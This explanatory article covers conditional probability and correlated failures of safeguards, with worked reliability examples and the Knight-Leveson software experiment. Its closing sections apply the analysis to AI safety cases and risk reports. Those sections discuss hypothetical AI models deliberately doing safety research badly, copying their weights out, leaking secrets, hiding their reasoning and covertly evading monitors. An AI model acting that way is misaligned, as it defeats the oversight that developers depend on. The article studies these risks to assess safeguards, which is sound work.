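# Outcome-conditioned selection effects in arguments about AI failure and safeguards

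## What does the fact that something happened tell us about the safeguards?

An outcome-conditioned selection effect is a distortion that arises when someone considers only the cases in which a particular outcome occurred. It often affects arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because in many of them people start from an event, such as a company releasing a system or an AI escaping from the computers meant to hold it, and then estimate how well the remaining protections would work. Containment is faulty more often in the cases where an AI escapes than in all the cases where somebody tried to contain one, because faults let the AI out. An escape is therefore probably a reason to trust the other protections less, though assuming that they are all worthless may go too far.

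A safeguard is any measure taken to prevent or limit harm, such as a test before release, a filter on a chatbot's answers, a monitor, containment or an emergency plan. Much of the argument about AI safeguards is in safety cases, red-team results and threat models.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the first formal safety cases appeared in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare, high-rise building safety and AI have since adopted the practice. The people responsible are supposed to maintain the case from the start of development until the system is retired.

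Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies it as empirical evidence, along with ordinary testing and user studies, and separates it from expert judgement and from evidence about a model's inner mechanisms. A threat model is a description of how harm could come about, usually as a series of steps. For example, an AI might acquire an aim that its developers did not intend, conceal it during testing, and later escape. Each step after the first presupposes the earlier ones, so if a threat model gives probabilities for these later steps, they are conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

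### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The conditional probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Conditioning means supposing or learning that something is the case and adjusting the probabilities to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths. Of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying. That is a marginal probability, an average over all circumstances before anyone learns which ones hold. About 16.6 million of those Americans were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of them died, so the chance of dying given that the person was at least 75 was 1.36/16.6, or 8.2%.

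The probability that a broken safeguard lets something through can be very different from the probability that a safeguard that let something through is broken. Similarly, an old person's chance of dying was 8.2%, but 57% of the people who died were old.

Bayes' rule connects them. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

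odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. In the American example, 57% of the people who died were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who lived, so the ratio is about 10. Multiplying by this ratio raises the odds of dying from roughly 0.0088 to 0.089, which is a probability of 8.2%, the same answer as before.

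### A safeguard that may be sound or broken

Suppose a safeguard is either sound or broken, and nobody can tell which by looking. With probability 0.9 it is sound, and one in 1,000 attempts gets past it. With probability 0.1 it is broken, and half do. Then one attempt gets through. How likely is it that the safeguard was broken?

Before the breach, the odds that the safeguard is broken are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. A breach has probability 0.5 if the safeguard is broken and 0.001 if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 500. After the breach, the odds are 500 to 9, about 56 to 1, and the probability that the safeguard was broken is 98%.

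The breach was a failure of the safeguard. We were uncertain whether the safeguard fails routinely or is a good one that fails one time in a thousand. The breach did not change the safeguard, which was in the same state before the attempt.

One breach raises the probability of a breach on the next attempt from about 5% (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5) to about 49%, because the safeguard is almost certainly the broken sort. An analyst who keeps using the 5% figure underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly ten, and one who uses the design figure of 1 in 1,000 underestimates it by a factor of almost 500.

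The 98% figure depends on how common broken safeguards were to begin with, because the likelihood ratio determines only the factor by which the odds change. If only one safeguard in 1,000 were broken to begin with, the same breach, with the same likelihood ratio of 500, would raise the probability of "broken" from 0.1% to about 33%. The safeguard would still be more likely to be sound but unlucky.

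The ratio can also be small, or below one. The table keeps the starting probability of "broken" at 10% and varies the event.

| Event | Probability if sound | Probability if broken | Likelihood ratio for "broken" | Probability of "broken" afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt gets through | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | 98% |
| One attempt gets through, but even a broken safeguard stops all but 1 in 500 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 | 18% |
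| One attempt fails | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| The company releases the system after a test that sound safeguards pass 95% of the time and broken ones 20% | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 2% |
| The company releases the system whatever the test shows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

An event favours "the safeguard had failed" only to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the weak likelihood principle. In the second row, a breach is only weak evidence that the safeguard had failed, because breaches are only slightly more likely with broken safeguards than with sound ones. In the fourth row, the event is evidence that the safeguard was sound, because the company would probably have held the system back if the safeguard had been broken. In the last row, the release gives an outsider no evidence either way, because it would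 have happened whether or not the safeguard had failed.

Evidence of both kinds can pile up. Suppose that the safeguard passes the test in the fourth row, the company releases the system, and the first attempt afterwards gets through. The ratios multiply, 0.21 × 500, to about 105, and the probability that the safeguard was broken comes out at 92%. The good test was worth something, but one breach outweighs it. (Multiplying is legitimate only if the test result and the breach have no further connection once the state of the safeguard is fixed. If the test used the same sort of attempt that later succeeded, they may well have one.)

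According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who disagree about the starting odds can still agree about the likelihoods when they have frequencies to go on, which is why scientists try to design experiments so that the likelihoods can be based on frequencies. Reliability engineers, for example, have records of how often pumps and generators fail. For an AI escaping from a real laboratory, both the starting odds and the likelihoods rest largely on judgement. A dispute about what the escape would show is often a dispute about one of those inputs, so it helps to ask which one.

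### Release, escape and survival

The events in these arguments relate to the safeguards in different ways, so the likelihood ratio has to be worked out differently for each.

Before systems are released, somebody inspects them and lets through those that do well, so the released systems are better on average than all those inspected. This is an ordinary selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to the answer has filtered the cases we see or reason about. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any much smaller ones. If the net cannot hold small fish, the catch would look the same whether or not the pond held smaller ones, so the likelihood ratio, as described in the previous section, is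 one.

With a filter, what we can infer from an event depends on how the speaker describes it. If a company acts on the results of a decent test, the fact that it released a system is evidence that the system is safe. But if the speaker describes the same release as "the company released a dangerous system", and the description is true, then the test missed the danger or the company didn't act on the result. An argument that starts from this second description has selected a case where the filter failed, so it cannot rely on the filter's average performance.

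An escape is a breach of a barrier, so it is itself a failure of the safeguard and usually counts against the safeguard's quality, as in the worked example. How strongly it counts depends on the rival explanations. The safeguard may have been good and the escape bad luck, or the AI may have been more capable than anything the designers had planned for. The second explanation doesn't reassure us about later safeguards, because they will have to contain the same AI.

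Survival and revival are different because the person who learns of the event could not have learned the opposite. Someone revived from cryonic storage (freezing after death, in the hope that later medicine can undo it) learns that civilisation lasted long enough to revive them, but if it had collapsed, they would not have woken to find out. Bostrom's standard example is intelligent life on Earth. He argues that its evolution here is not evidence that intelligent life evolves easily, so long as it would have evolved somewhere whether or not it does so easily, because observers only ever find themselves on planets where it evolved. Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking and Roger White, object that the fact to be explained is that life arose on this planet in particular, which is more probable if life arises easily. The disagreement is about how to state the evidence, so calculating the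 probabilities cannot settle it.

### Seeing a failure and causing one

So far we have discussed what to believe given that a safeguard failed. That is a separate question from what would happen if somebody made it fail, which we cannot in general work out from conditional probabilities.

Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, distinguishes observing that a barometer reads x, which is evidence about a coming storm, from setting the barometer to x, which is not. He writes the probability of y as P(y | x) when x is observed and P(y | do(x)) when x is set. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) makes the same distinction with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither.

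An observed value carries information about its causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, an intervention overrides a variable's normal causes, so its value no longer carries information about them. In a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, this means deleting only the arrows that point into the variable. Hausman (2010) says in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities* that conditioning takes the probability distribution as given, whereas intervening changes it.

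If an engineer with the right password switches off the sound-or-broken safeguard described earlier and lets an attempt through, the probability that the safeguard was broken beforehand is still 10%, despite the breach. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if we condition on everything that happened, including the switch-off. With the safeguard off, a breach was certain whether it was sound or broken, so the likelihood ratio is one. Pearl shows that this works in general. If a model includes a variable for whether someone forced the outcome, ordinary conditioning on that variable gives the effect of the intervention.

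Red-teaming is partly an intervention, because the testers choose the attack. But they do not choose whether it works, so a successful attack is evidence about the safeguard in a way that switching the safeguard off would not be.

The two probabilities can be far apart. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof for about the simplest case, in which a hidden cause is present with probability p and two other things each occur exactly when it is present. As an illustration, two locks might both fail if the maintenance crew is careless and both hold otherwise. If someone sees the first lock fail, the second has failed with probability 1, but if someone smashes the first lock, the probability that the second has failed is still p. If the crew is careless in one case out of a hundred, the two probabilities are 100% and 1%.

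The two probabilities are sometimes equal. Pearl gives a sufficient condition, roughly that the causes of the first event affect the second only through the first. If the two locks' failures are connected only because a burglar who gets past the first door reaches the second, then the second lock is as likely to fail when we see the first fail as when we make it fail.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, trace much of a long quarrel in decision theory to the distinction between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings it about. In arguments about AI, people tend to confuse the two when they move from a forecast to a recommendation. Suppose that emergency plans are mostly used at laboratories whose other safeguards were poor. It does not follow that writing a plan makes the other safeguards poor, or that a laboratory would be better off without one.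 Staff may relax once a plan exists, but that is a causal claim that needs its own evidence.

Nuclear regulators have to distinguish the two in routine work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a handbook for its risk analysts that works through an example of three emergency diesel generators, any one of which can power the plant's safety systems. The probability that all three fail, counting only combinations that involve a shared cause, is about 1 in 10,000. If an analyst learns that one generator has failed, the corresponding probability that the plant loses all three rises to 39 in 10,000. If the operators have taken one out of service for planned maintenance, it rises only to about 2.5 in 10,000. Both cases leave the plant with two generators, but a failure may have a cause that also affects the other two, while planned maintenance is not evidence of such a cause. NRC's *Basis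 for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) gives poor maintenance practices as an example of a shared cause. The ratio between the two probabilities falls once one adds the chance that the remaining generators fail independently of each other, which on the handbook's figures is about 7 in 10,000 in both cases. The totals are then roughly 46 and 9 in 10,000, so a plant where one generator has failed is about five times as likely to lose all its emergency power as a plant where one is out for maintenance.

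## When one safeguard fails, how likely is the next one to fail?

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail from one shared cause, such as the poor maintenance mentioned above or the tsunami that disabled most of the emergency generators at Fukushima in 2011. But two safeguards with no parts, staff or designers in common can still tend to fail together, because some situations are hard for both. Reliability engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s, mainly for software.

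A demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to work, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power for a reactor's shutdown system. The safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when a demand comes. The difficulty of a particular demand is the chance that the safeguard fails on it, and the average difficulty over all demands is the safeguard's marginal probability of failure. When several safeguards face the same demand and any one of them can prevent the accident alone, engineers often call each one a channel.

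### Easy and hard demands

Suppose a system has two channels, A and B. Of all demands, 99% are easy, and each channel fails on one easy demand in 10,000. The other 1% are hard, and each channel fails on one hard demand in 10. Nobody can tell beforehand which kind is coming. For each kind of demand, the two channels fail independently.

Each channel fails on 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 of all demands, or about 1.1 in 1,000. An analyst who knows only this figure and assumes independence will square it and expect both channels to fail on about 1.2 demands in a million. Both actually fail on 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² of demands, or about 100 in a million, which is about 83 times the analyst's estimate.

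Suppose that A has failed. Hard demands account for 0.0010 of A's total failure probability of 0.0011, so there is a 91% chance that the demand was hard. The probability that B will also fail on it is therefore 0.91 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.0001, or about 9%, compared with 0.11% before A's failure was known.

A third channel of the same kind would help less than its overall failure rate of 1.1 in 1,000 demands suggests. Once A and B have both failed, the demand is almost certainly hard, so the third channel fails one time in 10. Adding it therefore makes accidents only ten times rarer. With three channels, an accident estimate that assumes independent failures is too low by a factor of about 7,500.

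Here the analyst knows exactly how good both channels are, so a failure is evidence about the demand, whereas in the earlier example a breach was evidence about whether the safeguard was sound or broken. A broken safeguard will still be broken at the next attempt, so a breach raises the risk for that attempt too. But if A fails on a hard demand today, we should trust B less only on that same demand. If demands arrive independently, the risk of a failure tomorrow is still 0.11%. Real analysts are usually unsure about both the safeguard and the demand, so they have to make both kinds of update.

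### The general formula

The general theory starts with Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), which analyzes N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. People hoped that the programs would fail independently because the teams had worked independently.

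Eckhardt and Lee treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that might be written for a job. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of these programs that fail on input x. (They called it the intensity of coincident errors, but later authors call it the difficulty function.) If two teams work independently, their programs are separate draws, so the chance that both fail on a given input x is θ(x)². The next input is unknown, so the overall chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. This is larger than the square of the average of θ(x), unless θ is the same for practically every input.

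They illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%, because seeing one tail makes the 0.6 condition a bit more likely.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. Write θA(x) and θB(x) for the two difficulty functions and E for an average over all demands. Given the demand x, both channels fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), so over all demands:

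P(both fail) = E[θA × θB]

The covariance of the two difficulties is the average of (θA − E[θA]) × (θB − E[θB]). It is positive if demands that are harder than average for A tend to be harder than average for B. Multiplying out the brackets gives E[θA × θB] − E[θA] × E[θB], and so:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The first term is the independent estimate, the product of the marginal probabilities, and the covariance is the error in it. Dividing by A's marginal probability answers the question in this section's heading:

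P(B fails | A failed) = E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) / E[θA]

In the example with easy and hard demands, the covariance is about 0.000099. Dividing it by the probability that A fails, 0.0011, gives about 9%. Adding B's marginal failure probability, about 0.1%, brings the probability that B fails when A has failed to only slightly more, about 9.1%.

If the two channels have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. The covariance therefore depends on how much the difficulty varies, and a low average difficulty is no evidence of independence. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, the worst inputs cause 10% of programs to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would be enough to get the failure probability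 below one in a billion, but with this spread of difficulty it takes 17.

The formula assumes that the channels fail independently on any given demand. This is false if the programmers copied from each other or both channels share a power supply, and the joint probability of failure will then probably be even higher. The theory also applies outside software. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), R. P. Hughes used the same approach in 1987 to account for common-cause failures in systems without software.

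### When the channels differ

The table keeps channel A the same as in the example and varies channel B. In every row, B fails on 1.1 in 1,000 demands overall, so someone who saw only each channel's average failure rate could not tell the rows apart.

| How B behaves | Both fail, per million demands | Chance that B fails after A has failed | Compared with independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B finds the same demands hard as A does | 100 | 9.1% | 83 times worse |
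| B finds all demands equally difficult | 1.2 | 0.11% | the same |
| B finds a different 1% of demands hard | 0.21 | 0.02% | about 6 times better |

In the second row, A's failure is still strong evidence that the demand was hard for A. But B does equally well on every demand, so this evidence has no bearing on B. One channel with constant difficulty is therefore enough to restore independence, however uneven the other one is. (The covariance can also be zero when both difficulties vary, if the demands that are hard for A are no more or less likely than others to be hard for B.)

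In the third row the covariance is negative. When A fails, the demand was probably one of those that are hard for A, and B handles those well, so A's failure is a reason to trust B more than before. For example, if one alarm responds to heat and another to smoke, a fire that one misses might be the kind the other detects best.

Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming it in a real application. They do think it's reasonable to expect different methods to have somewhat different difficulty functions. If so, two different but equally reliable methods will on average do better than the same method used twice. If the second method is much worse than the first, its extra failures can cancel the benefit.

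### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

By the mid-1980s the independence assumption mattered in practice, because Airbus was using pairs of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and the Swedish railways were using them for signals. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

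Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

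Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of versions had very strongly linked failures. Version 3, from Virginia, failed on 0.23% of all the tests, but on 35% (325 of 936) of the tests that version 20, from Irvine, failed. Version 20 also failed on all 323 tests that version 8 failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8.

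These pairs are extreme. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) reexamined the data for all 162 possible pairs with one program from each university. Both programs failed on the same test at least once in only 36 pairs. In 72 pairs at least one program never failed, and in the other 54 both programs failed but never on the same test. Averaged over all 162 pairs, joint failures were 30 times as common as independence would imply. On those figures, when a Virginia program failed, a randomly chosen Irvine program had about a 2.5% chance of failing on the same test, compared with 0.08% over all tests.

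The programmers had not copied from one another, but some of them had made the same mistakes. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by looking at the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because they used the angle check differently, but the first program failed every test that the second did. About half of all the faults Knight and Leveson found were shared by two or more programs. Programs written by AI show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 of them and got 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in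 LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found shared failures well above chance even between different language models.

### The critics and the reply

Knight and Leveson's experiment annoyed some of the people who had developed N-version programming, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued mainly that their own experiments had produced very few identical faults, and that Knight and Leveson had not really tested N-version programming. In their view, the students had worked too casually on a small problem, with too little testing and no rigorous development rules.

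In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiments had never tested whether programs fail independently. The most recent one reported the number of faults in the programs, but two programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults, so a count of identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. They also pointed to a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method close to UCLA's and had Kelly on the team. That experiment did test for independence, and it again found that the programs did not fail independently.

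Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment of Kelly's, though they allowed that he may have picked difficult inputs on purpose. The students had done their own testing before the 200 tests, which were only a condition of entry. UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages against their six, but they said this was because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, which would make the programs more alike. UCLA's programmers were also students. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, a participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

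Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of programs give *similar* wrong answers, since otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. I think this depends on the application. Railway signals can turn red when two programs disagree, which makes a detected failure much less dangerous than an undetected one. An aircraft in flight often has no such safe state.

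The reply seems convincing on the main point. The claim that separate development produces independent failures is a general one, so one good counterexample refutes it. The critics might still be right that a stricter process would reduce joint failures, but, as Knight and Leveson said, nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment.

The experiment's implications for other systems are less clear. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. The experiment does not show that using several programs is pointless, although some readers thought it did. Popov and colleagues calculate that the average pair of programs failed 64 times less often than the average single program, but still 30 times more often than it would have if the two programs had failed independently.

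They also warn against applying either of these numbers to a new project. Suppose better methods made every program 100 times more reliable. If pairs were still 30 times as likely to fail as they would be if their two programs failed independently, a pair would fail on about one demand in a billion. If pairs were still 64 times less likely to fail than a single program, a pair would fail on about one demand in 10 million. There is no theory that predicts which ratio, if either, would stay the same.

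### How bad can it get?

To use the covariance formula, an analyst needs to know how difficulty varies for both channels, which is almost never known for software. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) shows how to calculate the worst case from less information.

The paper's example is a reactor protection system with two channels, either of which can deal with a demand. The X channel contains hardware and software, and the Y channel contains only hardware. In the real case behind the paper, engineers could sort the demands into fewer than 20 types by the equipment each type needed. The reactor's safety case already included estimates of how often the hardware would fail on each type. For the software, there was only an average probability of failure over all demands.

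In the worst case, the software fails on the demands where the Y hardware is most likely to fail. So the method assigns as much of the software's total failure probability as possible to the type of demand with the highest Y failure probability, until the software fails on every demand of that type. It then assigns the rest to the type with the next highest Y failure probability, and so on until none is left. This is called "bin-filling", where each type of demand is a bin. Multiplying the amount in each bin by the Y hardware's failure probability for that bin, and adding up the results, gives the highest possible probability that the software and the Y hardware fail together.

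Suppose the Y hardware behaves like channel B in the original example, and the software fails on 1.1 demands in 1,000. Hard demands make up 1% of the total, so the software's failures could all fall on hard demands. In that worst case, the software fails on 11% of them. The software and the Y hardware then fail together on 0.0011 × 0.1 of demands, or 110 in a million, which is 91 times the independent estimate. The original example, at 83 times, was already close to the worst case for those averages.

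If the software instead failed on 2% of demands, half of its failures would cover all the hard demands and the other half would be on easy ones. The joint probability would be 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.0001, or about 1,000 in a million, with nearly all of it still coming from the hard demands.

A bound for the whole system also has to include the cases where the hardware of both channels fails. The paper adds these in, which is slightly pessimistic. The X hardware and the X software will sometimes fail on the same demand, and the sum counts that demand twice. But the method assumes that all demands of one type are equally difficult, and that the two channels fail independently within a type. If some demands within a type are harder than others for both channels, the worst-case bound could be too optimistic. According to the paper, the assumption is more plausible for hardware than for software,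 since demands of one type rely on the same equipment.

*Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) gives a bound that needs even less information, for two programs with the same difficulty function. If one program has failed, the probability that the other also fails is at most its probability of failing on the hardest demand. In the original example this bound is 10%, close to the true 9%.

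They also calculate how wrong the independent estimate can be when we know only the ratio k between the highest and the lowest difficulty. For small failure probabilities, the true figure is at most (k + 1)²/4k times the estimate. They had data on about 3,000 programs that people had written to solve one simple mathematical problem. 23% of the programs failed on the hardest input and 10% on the easiest. The ratio is about 2.25, so the true figure would be at most 17% above the independent estimate. In the example with easy and hard demands, the ratio is 1,000, and the true figure could be 250 times the estimate. The error from assuming independence therefore depends largely on how much harder the hardest demands are than the easiest.

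Bishop and Strigini say there is not yet a credible way to estimate these difficulties for a particular safety system before it is built. An analyst who knows nothing about the hardest demand cannot rule out a difficulty of 1, in which case the bound guarantees only that two programs are no worse than one.

### Looking back from an accident

So far the analyst has known that one channel failed and has asked about the other. After an accident, people look back and ask which safeguards had failed. Reliability engineers have a measure for this called Fussell-Vesely importance, which is the probability that a component had failed, given that the whole system failed:

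importance of A = P(A failed and the system failed) / P(the system failed)

(Stricter definitions count only failures that contributed to the accident, but that makes no difference in the case discussed next.)

Suppose an accident happens only if every layer of protection fails. Then every layer has failed in every accident, so each layer's importance, the fraction of accidents in which it failed, is 1. This is true whatever the layer's quality and however the failures are correlated. A layer that fails on half of all demands and one that fails on one in a million both have an importance of 1.

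After such an accident, all the safeguards turn out to have failed. This follows from the way the system was built, so it doesn't show that any of them was bad. To judge how good a safeguard was, we need the likelihood ratio.

The measure also doesn't show which layer to improve, since every layer gets the same score. Separating demands by difficulty is more useful for that. In the original example, halving A's failure rate on hard demands would prevent about half of the accidents, while halving it on easy demands would prevent almost none.

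A layer's importance falls below 1 if the hazard can bypass it. Suppose A and B fail together on 100 demands in a million, and the hazard bypasses both on another 300. A has then failed in only about a quarter of accidents. An emergency plan that people use only after an accident did not have to fail for the accident to happen, so the accident does not imply that the plan will fail. The plan's chance of failing, like B's after A has failed, depends on whether the situations that defeat the other layers are also hard for the plan.

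## Do AI safety cases count their layers of protection correctly?

If a monitor and a code review each miss 1% of sabotage attempts, one attempt in 10,000 will get past both only if the review works as well on the attempts the monitor missed as on the others. Anyone who multiplies the two figures in a safety case assumes this. AI developers mostly avoid the mistake in their published reports because they don't multiply numbers. They grade their layers in words and sometimes consider how one layer would perform if another had failed.

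### How a safety case combines its claims

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed an early framework for AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). It requires a developer to show that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a stated period, for example that the probability is below 0.1%. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the people and ordinary software around the models. It then replaces the claim "this won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the server. After justifying its assumptions about where the system will run, it divides the system into parts, such as one model and the classifier that monitors its outputs. It then argues that the parts are unlikely to cause any of the outcomes, first individually and then together.

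Safety cases use four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, and a control argument is that it couldn't do so given the restrictions in place. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI won't cause a catastrophe even though it could. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

The result is a diagram of claims and the subclaims that support them. Developers can give each claim a probability and combine these into an overall risk. Whether the combination is right depends on how the claims are joined. Suppose there are four outcomes to rule out, each with a probability of 0.02%. Adding these probabilities gives an upper limit of 0.08% on the chance that at least one outcome happens, however closely the outcomes are related, because any overlap only lowers that chance.

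Multiplying is not. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together 0.1% of the time if they are independent, which would just meet the 0.1% threshold. But if all we know is that each layer fails 10% of the time, the joint probability could be anything from zero to 10%. The product that is always correct uses conditional probabilities:

P(A, B and C all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A failed) × P(C fails | A and B failed)

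Control arguments, one of the four kinds, already have the right form for this. In a control argument, Clymer and colleagues assume that some of the models are pursuing their best strategy for causing a catastrophe, and a red team tests whether such a strategy would succeed. This estimates how well the restrictions work once trustworthiness has failed, so a developer can multiply the estimate by the probability that trustworthiness fails. Combining an inability argument with a trustworthiness argument is harder, since both rest on tests that a deceptive AI might distort. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling out such deception will probably take fundamental advances in research.

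### Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic finished a pilot report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report (Anthropic, 2025) relied on three general claims: that the model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

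The company then considered nine routes to disaster and graded how much reassurance each layer gave. Three of these routes show how the grades vary.

| Route | Model's lack of inclination | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other main factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Often doing safety research badly on purpose | Strong | Weak | Limited dependence on AI for this research |
| Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Moderate | Strong | Security of the weights, limited abilities, limited stakes |
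| Leaking the company's secrets to harm it | Moderate | Weak | None listed |

Anthropic did not multiply these grades. Its staff could not agree on a precise probability, and the report's conclusion is that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

The layers in the table are not independent. The model's limited abilities often do not appear as a separate layer, because they mainly give Anthropic confidence that simple monitoring will be enough. A model that could hide its reasoning would weaken both the monitoring and the tests that support the claim about its goals.

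Anthropic did look for this common cause. For each of the three claims, it considered whether the model could have distorted the evidence through deliberate deception, and judged this highly unlikely each time. For example, a model pretending to be unreliable would have had to keep up the pretense while Anthropic was training it hard to be more reliable. On the second claim, Anthropic argued that the model could hardly have fooled the tests without giving itself away in its written reasoning or elsewhere, partly because it was so unreliable at complex tasks. But that unreliability is the first claim, so if the first claim is wrong, the second also loses some support.

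For some routes, Anthropic also considered how monitoring would work once the model was inclined to do harm. An odd situation might push the model from its usual helpful behaviour into a single act of sabotage, but Anthropic expected that such situations would often also make it less effective or less subtle. If so, the failure of one layer makes the next more likely to succeed, as with the heat and smoke alarms in the previous section. The opposite is true of deliberately poor research, because a model can do easy things badly without writing down any reasoning, so the cases most likely to happen unnoticed also leave the monitors nothing to find.

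Anthropic kept the approach for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the report generally presented the evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places.

### A formula without numbers

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a calculation. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about from severe misalignment it might have missed, and divides the latter into a pervasive kind and a kind that appears only in particular contexts. For each, the risk is roughly the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to fail to stop the harm. Anthropic still grades these in words, for example calling severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very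 unlikely".

This structure is better than a plain list because the last factor, prevention, varies with the kind of misalignment. Anthropic says it would be "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment. A single average grade would overstate the chance of preventing harm from the pervasive kind.

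The structure leaves one large dependence. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight on purpose. If that claim is false, the absence of observed misalignment would be much weaker evidence of alignment and the monitoring would catch less, so two of the factors would rise together.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Suppose the first claim is 90% likely to be true. If it is true, the chance of dangerous misalignment is 1% and the chance of failing to stop it is 5%. If it is false, those chances are 10% and 80%. The averages over both possibilities are 1.9% and 12.5%, and multiplying them gives 0.24%. The correct figure is about 0.85% (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8), which is 3.6 times as high. About 95% of it comes from the possibility that the first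 claim is false. Anthropic's list of limitations starts with the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it expects, which seems right.

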